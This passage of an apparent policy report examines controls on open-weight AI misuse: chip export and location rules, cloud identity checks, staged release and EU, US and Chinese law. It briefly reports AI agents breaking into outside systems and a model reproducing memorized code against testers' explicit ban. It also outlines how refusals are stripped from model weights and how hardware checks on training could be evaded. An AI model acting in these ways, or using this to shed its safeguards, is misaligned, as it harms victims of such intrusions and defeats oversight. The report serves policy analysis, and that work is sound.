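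However, the difficulty of tracing attacks is a poor defence of the most extreme predictions. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, people would have noticed the damage even without knowing which model was responsible. Lambert's argument is therefore fairly strong evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but weak evidence against a moderate rise in theft, spying or extortion.

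Events soon made Lambert less confident. In late October, so many critical software flaws were disclosed that people began to call the month "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, he largely stood by his earlier argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the disruption ahead. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a new period of instability.

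Black October is weak evidence against open models in particular. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that are disclosed, and the number of disclosures doesn't show which models people used to find those flaws. Lambert also points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get victims to visit it before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

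## Controls on chips and on rented computing

Even when an altered model's files are free and nobody can recall them, everyone who uses the model needs a processor to run it. The United States restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to some of the chips that foreign companies rent. These rules aim to slow rival countries' AI programmes and hardly affect a person who alters a model at home. Similar rules could make it riskier to misuse the largest models, however, because most people who want to run those have to rent a server.

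### Export limits on gaming cards

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits a year later. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the department that runs export controls. It rates chips by a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

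An RTX 5090 can perform about 838 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 6,700. The 2023 rule has an exemption for consumer chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, but it doesn't cover gaming cards that score 4,800 or more, which include the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090.

| Hardware | Memory | Approximate score |
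|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 2,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 5,300 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 6,700 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 15,800 |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 127,000 |

The score measures arithmetic performance but doesn't account for memory, which mainly determines what a private computer can run. The DGX Spark has four times as much memory as an RTX 5090 but scores less than a third as high. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made a version of the RTX 4090 with slightly less computing power but the same 24 GB of memory, so it could run the same models at nearly the same speed. A later Chinese version of the RTX 5090 had a quarter less memory than the original.

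Banned cards still reach China. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and repair shops that salvage parts from dead cards and modify them by hand. Some workshops fit an RTX 4090 with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to 快科技's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026).

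At least one American retailer now asks buyers to help prevent smuggling. Micro Center required a customer buying an RTX 5090 to show photo ID, say where the card would be located and promise to keep it in the country, Morales reported in October in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (2026). The paperwork follows federal guidance but doesn't appear to be a federal requirement, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The form has no space for the card's serial number, 快科技 notes, so an investigator who found a card abroad could not easily match it to a buyer.

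Even a complete register of buyers would do little to enforce safeguards. The police could use it to look up who owns a powerful card but not what the owner does with it, and most people who own gaming cards use them to play games.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere they aren't allowed to be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published similar text as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers chips that companies export or move within a foreign country.

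The bill allows several kinds of check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips themselves. A signal can reveal a chip's rough location because no reply can travel faster than light. If a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the response, then

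maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Network delays mean the true distance is shorter, so the reply time to a nearby server is often enough to show which country the chip is in.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm this account. It already sells a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate what country the chips are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

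Inspections may be easier to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random, so a smuggler could move chips away before an inspector arrives. The government's own costs would be small, at an estimated $12 million through 2031 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

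In late 2026, Congress was still deciding whether to include the bill in the defence package. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills that would restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

If the bill passes, it will have little effect on the misuse of open-weight models. It doesn't apply to cards bought and used in the United States, and a computer that stays offline sends no location signal. Even a perfect check would show only where a card such as an RTX 5090 is, not whether its owner is playing a game or training a model to write ransomware.

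### Why a chip cannot recognise harmful fine-tuning

Some researchers want to build limits into chips on how people use them, as well as where. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND examined two designs. In the first, a chip stops working after a certain amount of use unless its owner obtains a new licence code. In the second, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, which would keep people from building a large cluster out of small machines. Both designs control the amount of computing, so neither would stop a job that fits on one card.

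Limits of this kind were still proposals in late 2026, and the Chip Security Act requires checks on whether chips have been diverted, not on how they are used. The proposed limits also face opposition from both sides of the trade dispute. Nvidia publicly rejected built-in kill switches in 2025, and GamersNexus reports that China's internet regulator has demanded answers about possible American backdoors in Nvidia chips.

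Making a chip that blocks only harmful fine-tuning would be harder. The processor multiplies large grids of numbers and makes small adjustments to an adapter when the hospital in the earlier example trains a model on its discharge letters. It does the same calculations in the same order when someone trains the same model to stop refusing, but with different numbers because they represent different text.

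In principle, the driver (the software that operates the card) could convert those numbers back into text and have a second model check it. But the user controls the computer and could disguise the text. A model represents each word or word fragment by an arbitrary number, so the user could shuffle these numbers and rearrange the matching rows of weights. Training would then give the same result, but the driver would decode the examples into gibberish.

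A ban on all training would also fail, because people can remove refusals by editing the weights without training. They run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, compare its internal activity on the two sets to find the pattern associated with refusal, then use simple arithmetic to stop the weights from producing that pattern. Nearly all of this uses the graphics card in the same way as running the model normally, and an ordinary processor can do the final arithmetic.

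New limits would also miss the cards that people already own, including millions with enough memory to train adapters for mid-sized models. A manufacturer can release a restrictive update, but owners can decline it, keep their old software and disconnect the computer from the internet. Nobody could enforce a recall either, since most sellers have no record of who has each card now. Restricting only new cards would make the old ones more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the restriction.

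### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has made one large-scale attempt to restrict what people do with its consumer cards. In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because other people wanted them for mining Ether, a cryptocurrency that card owners could then earn by performing calculations. In February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at Ether mining without affecting games. In May, it added the limiter to new units of three faster cards, but units already sold kept their full speed.

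In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that disabled the limiter on the RTX 3060. By late summer, miners had found ways to recover about 70% of normal speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum, the network behind the currency, stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter that autumn, about 20 months after introducing it. The limiter had been fully effective for at most about six of those months.

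Blocking Ether mining was much easier than blocking harmful fine-tuning would be. Mining repeats one well-known calculation for weeks, and hardly anyone needs that calculation for anything else. Nvidia also wanted the limiter to work, because angry gamers were bad for its business. Harmful fine-tuning has no distinctive calculation for a chip designer to target, and restricting training in general would affect universities, hospitals and much of Nvidia's own market.

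A partial restriction was also more useful against mining than it would be against the removal of safeguards. A miner's income depends on speed, so halving a card's speed makes it a poor investment even if it can still mine. But safeguards have to be removed from a model only once. On a processor at half speed, removing them from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take an hour instead of 30 minutes, and the slowdown would not affect anyone who downloaded the result.

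The limiter's failure is weaker evidence about data-centre chips. Their makers can build protections into the hardware, where they are harder to defeat than in a driver, and large customers depend on the manufacturer for support and further supplies. Miners also had an unusually strong incentive to break the limiter, since extra speed earned them money. But someone who wanted to evade a limit on AI training could use an older card, whereas many miners needed whatever new cards they could get.

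### Identity rules for cloud companies

Renting offers a better chance of enforcement because a company controls the user's access to the processor. Until recently, though, US export controls largely did not cover it. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that nobody could legally sell to it.

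In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any who trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the reporting requirement.

Later measures have mainly concerned China:

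| Measure | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and reports of large training runs | Not finalised under Biden |
| Chip export rule of January 2026 | Makes some chip sales to China depend on the buyer's checks on remote users | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would bring remote use of chips under export controls | Passed the House |
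| Cloud Security Act | Would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres that provide a lot of computing to companies from China and certain other countries | In force |

The January 2026 rule relaxed one restriction by having BIS consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In return, the seller must describe how the buyer checks its customers. The seller must also list intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

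Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act had the same complaint about rented computing, but their bill relies on cloud companies to report customers voluntarily. A company that reports a customer may lose the business, so this system will probably work best against customers who would embarrass the company anyway.

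The November rule is the strictest of these measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip sales. The rule applies to certain American-controlled chips wherever they are, so it can apply to a cloud company in Malaysia as well as one in Virginia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also covers companies that move chips from permitted work to serving restricted customers.

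But the rule applies only when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides such customers with computing above a total score of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each. A group of 24 H100s, enough to repeat Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 in about four days, has a score of about 380,000, or 3% of the limit. The rule also depends on where a customer's company is headquartered, so it doesn't cover an American criminal who rents an American server.

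The AI reporting duty in the 2024 proposal would have missed safeguard removal by an even larger margin. The order behind the proposal set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 100 trillion operations per second, 2,200 GPU-hours come to about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, so the threshold was about 125,000 times higher than the job's total. The identity checks would have been more relevant, because they would have applied to every foreign customer, however much computing they used.

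### What a cloud company could detect

A cloud company could watch its customers more closely than it does now, but each improvement in detection requires more access to their data.

| What the company examines | What it could learn | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Who rented which processors, and for how long | Low, since it already has most of these |
| Processor load and network traffic | Whether a job is probably training, and roughly how large it is | Moderate |
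| Stored files | Which model the customer is using | High |
| Training examples and the model's answers | Whether the customer is removing refusals | Very high, since these may include patient records or trade secrets |

The first two levels might identify someone who trains a very large new model, because few customers rent thousands of processors for months. They would not distinguish safeguard removal from the hospital's work on its letters. To do that, the company would have to read the examples or test the finished model, and a test might not settle the question because ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model refuse less. Customers can also block this kind of inspection with an H100 mode that encrypts data on the way in and out and prevents even the server's owner from reading the chip's memory. Hospitals and banks have good reason to use this mode.

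False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 fine-tuning jobs is meant to remove safeguards, and that a detector catches 90% of these but flags 1% of the innocent jobs. Among a million jobs, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so about 11 of every 12 flagged jobs would be innocent. The same problem will arise whenever harmful jobs are rare.

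Identity checks avoid much of this trouble because they don't require anyone to judge the customer's job. They help mainly after an attack, when investigators who have traced it to a rented server can ask who paid for the server. A criminal can evade the checks by using stolen documents or a front company, or by choosing a provider in a country that doesn't require them. On rental marketplaces, where the machine may be a gaming computer in someone's home, the marketplace would have to run the checks, because the card's owner has no practical way to investigate a customer who rents it for ten minutes.

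### Leaving small amounts of computing free

Proposals for much stricter control usually exempt small users. One of the strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. Countries that joined would move every group of connected AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered, monitored facilities, but smaller groups would be exempt. The treaty would also ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations or further training an existing one with more than 10²³, and it would monitor training from 10²² operations upwards.

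No ordinary home machine comes near the hardware limit. An RTX 5090 runs typical training at about a fifth of an H100's speed, so exceeding the limit would take more than 75 of them. Those cards would cost over $700,000 at the October 2026 price and draw about 43 kilowatts, close to the most a large American house can take from the grid.

Many rented machines would be exempt too. A server with eight H100s has half the permitted computing power. On such a server, 2,200 GPU-hours would take 11 or 12 days and 600 would take about three, so a practised team could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards without using a registered facility. The limits on training would not cover the job either, as the table shows. Where the table's first three figures were calculated from GPU-hours, the rate used was 100 trillion operations per second.

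| Job or limit | Operations |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the hospital's letters | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Removing refusals from GLM-5.3, Anthropic's figure | about 8 × 10²⁰ |
| MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 10²² |
| MIRI draft: ban on further training of a finished model | 10²³ |
| MIRI draft: ban on training a new model | 10²⁴ |
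| US order behind the 2024 proposal: reporting | 10²⁶ |

An H100 can theoretically perform about ten times as many operations per second as the table assumes. Even at that speed, the GLM-5.3 job would stay just below the level where monitoring begins.

The draft treaty aims to prevent new and more capable systems, not the misuse of existing ones, so this isn't a flaw in it. But its approach would be hard to adapt to safeguards. Removing refusals from the Llama model takes less computation than the hospital's work, so any limit low enough to catch it would also catch the hospital. A hardware limit that covered a single RTX 5090 would make ordinary gamers regulated owners of AI equipment. Inspectors would have to visit homes, which would be far more expensive and much more intrusive than checking data centres.

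### Which models these controls affect

Controls on chips and rented computing do very little to restrict the use of a model that fits on a home computer. Its user can buy the hardware legally in most countries, or already has it, and can alter and run the model without an internet connection. Export rules may make the fastest cards more expensive or less convenient to get in China, but slower machines with more memory can run larger models. Identity checks would affect only people who chose to rent, and someone worried about being identified could run a smaller model at home.

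Some models need a server to run. An altered GLM-5.3, for example, can be downloaded for free, but running it takes about eight H100s. An identity rule that covered rentals of any size could therefore create a record of each person who rents such a server. That would modestly deter a fraudster who needs the model every day for months, and it might give the police a lead. It would do less against a state or a well-funded group that owns its servers.

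One server can answer hundreds of users at once, so someone could rent one under a false name and sell access to an altered model for cryptocurrency. The cloud company would see one customer with a busy server, much as it would with any company that offers a chatbot. Authorities would have to find the seller by posing as buyers or following the payments.

Controlling rented servers will also become less useful if smaller models keep improving. Osman forecasts that a model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Abilities that now require a server would then be available on a card that anyone can use in private. Rental rules would still cover the newest and largest open-weight models, where the added delay and risk of identification may matter most, but they would cover each generation only for a limited time.

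## Decisions before release and legal duties on developers

A developer can decide who uses its model and on what terms until it publishes the weights, after which nobody can. The European Union, California and New York have put legal duties on the developers of powerful models, but none of these laws forbids publishing weights. The EU also treats some people who modify a model as developers, but only if they use thousands of times more computation than it takes to remove safeguards. Developers can take precautions voluntarily, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. Later tests suggest that the delay did little to make the published model safer.

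### The last decision that one party controls

Before release, the developer has the weights on its own servers and can retrain the model, limit access to it or shelve it. After release, a hosting site can delete its own copy and a cloud company can turn away a customer, but each controls only one route to the model. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many stages of modification in different countries, which makes it hard to work out who is accountable when one causes harm.

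Rules for developers are comparatively easy to enforce because the companies are few and well known, and they publish weights publicly. But a fine imposed after publication leaves the files in circulation.

Developers make some of the important choices well before release. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's documentation calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai may not have expected the training to work so well, but it chose to do it. A developer that plans to publish its weights could leave out such training, though it might then have a weaker coding model to sell.

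### Options other than immediate release

A developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own service, as Anthropic did when it gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. This preserves every safeguard but removes the benefits of private use. The protection also lasts only a limited time, since AISI estimated that open-weight models reach the hacking ability of closed ones four to seven months later.

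Staged release means widening access step by step before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend it because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. The early stages are reversible only if the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had shared them over BitTorrent.

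Developers can also publish a less capable version. Filtering the pretraining data can remove specialist biology knowledge, but it works poorly for hacking. A smaller model can still be harmful. A specialist built working exploits for Chrome with help from GLM-5.3-Flash.

The fourth option is to remove the model's safeguards before release, measure what it can then do, and publish it only if the result is acceptable. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. This is the most informative test for an open-weight model because a determined user can remove the safeguards after release, as CAISI (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

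Removing refusals for such a test takes little compute. Anthropic needed 2,200 GPU-hours for GLM-5.3, about 0.1% of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Measuring what the altered model can do is harder. The security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, and found that code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also kept reproducing such code when the testers had explicitly forbidden it. Such a test may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. Other tests may understate what a model can do, because attackers have months to improve on the developer's methods.

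The developer also has to decide in advance what result would stop the release. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that publication would cause $10 billion of damage, and that a month of testing would reveal the danger in four cases out of five. The expected damage avoided is

0.05 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $400 million

so the test is worthwhile if a month's delay costs users less than that. But if the developer would publish whatever the test showed, the only benefit left is the extra month for others to prepare.

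### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model's abilities would help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks". It promised a staged release in which selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls before publishing the weights. It also launched a service that scans code for vulnerabilities and offered scans to the maintainers of open-source software.

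ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as planned. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026) reports that the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. Those companies are the best able to screen their users' requests, and criminals would ignore the licence.

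The delay doesn't seem to have made the model less capable. Z.ai reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, both at the announcement and in the documentation released with the weights. On ExploitBench it reported 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have reused its earlier scores, but CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all found strong hacking ability in the model after its release.

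The extra work also did not produce safeguards that held against the simple techniques Fasano and colleagues tried. Irregular tested the official weights unaltered, and the model refused none of its 13 attack scenarios. This is weaker evidence of poor safety training than it sounds, because Z.ai says it designed the safeguards to allow authorised security testing, and a simulated attack may look like an authorised test. The unaltered model refused most openly harmful requests, but those refusals largely disappeared when Anthropic altered the weights. Two more weeks of ordinary safety training would probably not have prevented that.

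The delay was also too short for a thorough outside assessment. For GLM-5.2, CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after release. The table shows when the main assessments of GLM-5.3 came out.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | −14 |
| Z.ai publishes the weights | 28 August | 0 |
| CAISI's assessment | 17 September | 20 |
| Anthropic's assessment | 29 September | 32 |
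| News reports of Irregular's assessment | 29 October | 62 |
| Assessment by Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 63 |

Z.ai's partners may have learned something useful in those two weeks, and defenders could fix some flaws before anyone could run the model privately. But two weeks is only about a tenth of the lag that AISI measured, and far less than the months Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview. Z.ai also announced the release date before the evaluation began, which suggests it did not expect the results to change its decision. A longer delay, with a stated condition for cancelling the release, would have been a much more serious precaution.

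### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as putting a model on the market, even if the download is free.

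Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or reach.

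| Model | Copyright policy and data summary | Technical documentation | Risk testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no systemic risk | Required | Required | Not required |
| Open, no systemic risk | Required | Exempt | Not required |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | Required | Required | Required |

The computing threshold is a rough measure of danger. By the usual formula, a model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.3, reaches 10²⁵ operations only after about 42 trillion training tokens:

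10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion

If Z.ai had used 30 trillion tokens, the total training computation would be about 7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Even the most capable open hacking model of the summer could therefore fall below the threshold and outside the associated duties until the Commission designated it. Computation for later training counts towards the total, so extensive practice on hacking tasks could push a model over the threshold, but the total does not show what the developer used the computation for.

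For models above the threshold, the Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks. It does not explicitly require weights to stay private or safeguards to survive retraining. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree that their safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and that they will take into account how they distribute the model. Under a strict reading, this commitment would be very hard to meet for open-weight models, since no existing safeguard reliably withstands fine-tuning. Meta declined to sign the code.

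### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a model may also become a provider under the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the threshold for fine-tuning at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the changes.

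Removing safeguards takes far less computation than that. The table is based on the same processor speed estimates as before and on the assumption that GLM-5.3's original training took 10²⁵ operations.

| Alteration | Operations | One third of original training | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ | over 10 million times |
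| Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the hospital's letters | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10²³ | about 500,000 times |
| Largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10²¹ | about 600 times |
| Removing refusals from GLM-5.3, Anthropic's figure | 8 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4,000 times |

A modifier would need more than nine million GPU-hours to reach the threshold for GLM-5.3. That would cost about $18.5 million at $2 an hour, the rental rate behind Anthropic's $4,400 figure. Even if Anthropic's processors had run ten times as fast as the table assumes, its job would have used only about 1/400 of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

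The Commission had good reasons to set a high threshold. Thousands of companies fine-tune models for their own work, and most could not handle a developer's duties. But this leaves nobody with those duties for a typical altered copy. Z.ai isn't responsible for what someone else did to GLM-5.3, and the person who did it is far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that person could also cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own work.

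A rule based on what a system produces avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much computation anyone used. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, amendments to the Act ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The authorities still have to find the person who made the system.

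### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce the model's risks, and restrict access to the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

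The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests covered safety at the developers of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed away from voluntary talks.

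The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. On 11 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

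A recall order for open weights could require the developer to take down its own page and hosts to block the official files in Europe, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission's strongest power is therefore most useful before publication, but the Act doesn't require developers to get permission to publish.

Regulators also have trouble detecting problems before release. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel may matter more for open weights than any later inspection, because an employee could warn regulators about a dangerous release in time to stop it.

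### The United States

American policy on open weights was unsettled in late 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish them. A year later, reports that the administration was considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open models prompted the industry letter in their defence. The federal government now reviews leading models as part of their release, but what it should do about open models remains a big question, according to ChinaTechNews.

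At a White House summit on 29 September, technology executives signed what Trump reportedly called a "morally binding" document in which AI companies agreed to police themselves, according to Wright. Five days earlier, two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, had proposed a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The summit document carries no legal penalties, and those in the bill would apply only if Congress passed it.

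State laws already impose some duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

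Both laws mainly require developers to disclose their precautions, which could embarrass a company that published a dangerous model without testing it. Neither law prohibits open weights or requires safeguards that survive retraining. A model with 40 billion active parameters would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so many strong open-weight models are probably exempt. Both laws also face opposition in Washington, where Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

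### China

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the Chinese public. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services have had to follow content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under an accompanying technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions. These rules give the government a great deal of control over services inside the country, but they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there.

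These rules therefore largely don't cover publishing weights for anyone to download. A company in Shanghai that offered an altered GLM-5.3 as a public chatbot would be breaking them, but someone in another country who ran the same file would not. The refusal standard also tests the original model, so a model could pass and someone could alter it the next day to stop refusing.

The Chinese government could stop a release, because the leading developers depend on its goodwill. But no law required Z.ai's delay, which seems to have been the company's own decision. Baptista and Chen quote the Concordia researcher's view that Chinese practices for managing the risks of open weights are "becoming more sophisticated", which fairly describes the delay.

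### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute over whether to restrict open weights concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a way to assess this risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to start with a specific threat, then consider how easily someone could carry it out with existing tools, how well existing defences work, and what an open model changes. A model that gives instructions for a crime adds little risk if a web search provides the same instructions. NTIA used similar reasoning in its 2024 report, which advised the US government to monitor open models and prepare to act, but not to restrict them yet.

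GLM-5.3 probably gave the public a hacking ability that no earlier open model had. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm over such models may exceed the threat, but its evidence is about a different model, Kimi K3. When American and British government testers tried K3 in July, it failed to take full control of a target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. K3's failure makes GLM-5.3's results look more significant. A month later, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. CAISI scored K3 at 32% on ExploitBench and later gave GLM-5.3 61%, although the testers may have used different settings.

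GLM-5.3's capabilities look less new next to those of closed models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models were at least as capable, and people sometimes get around their safeguards, but the providers can see such attempts and ban the user. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents could help criminals at many stages of an attack, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, with a person checking in only occasionally. On this view, an open model can add a lot of risk even when a stronger closed one is already on sale.

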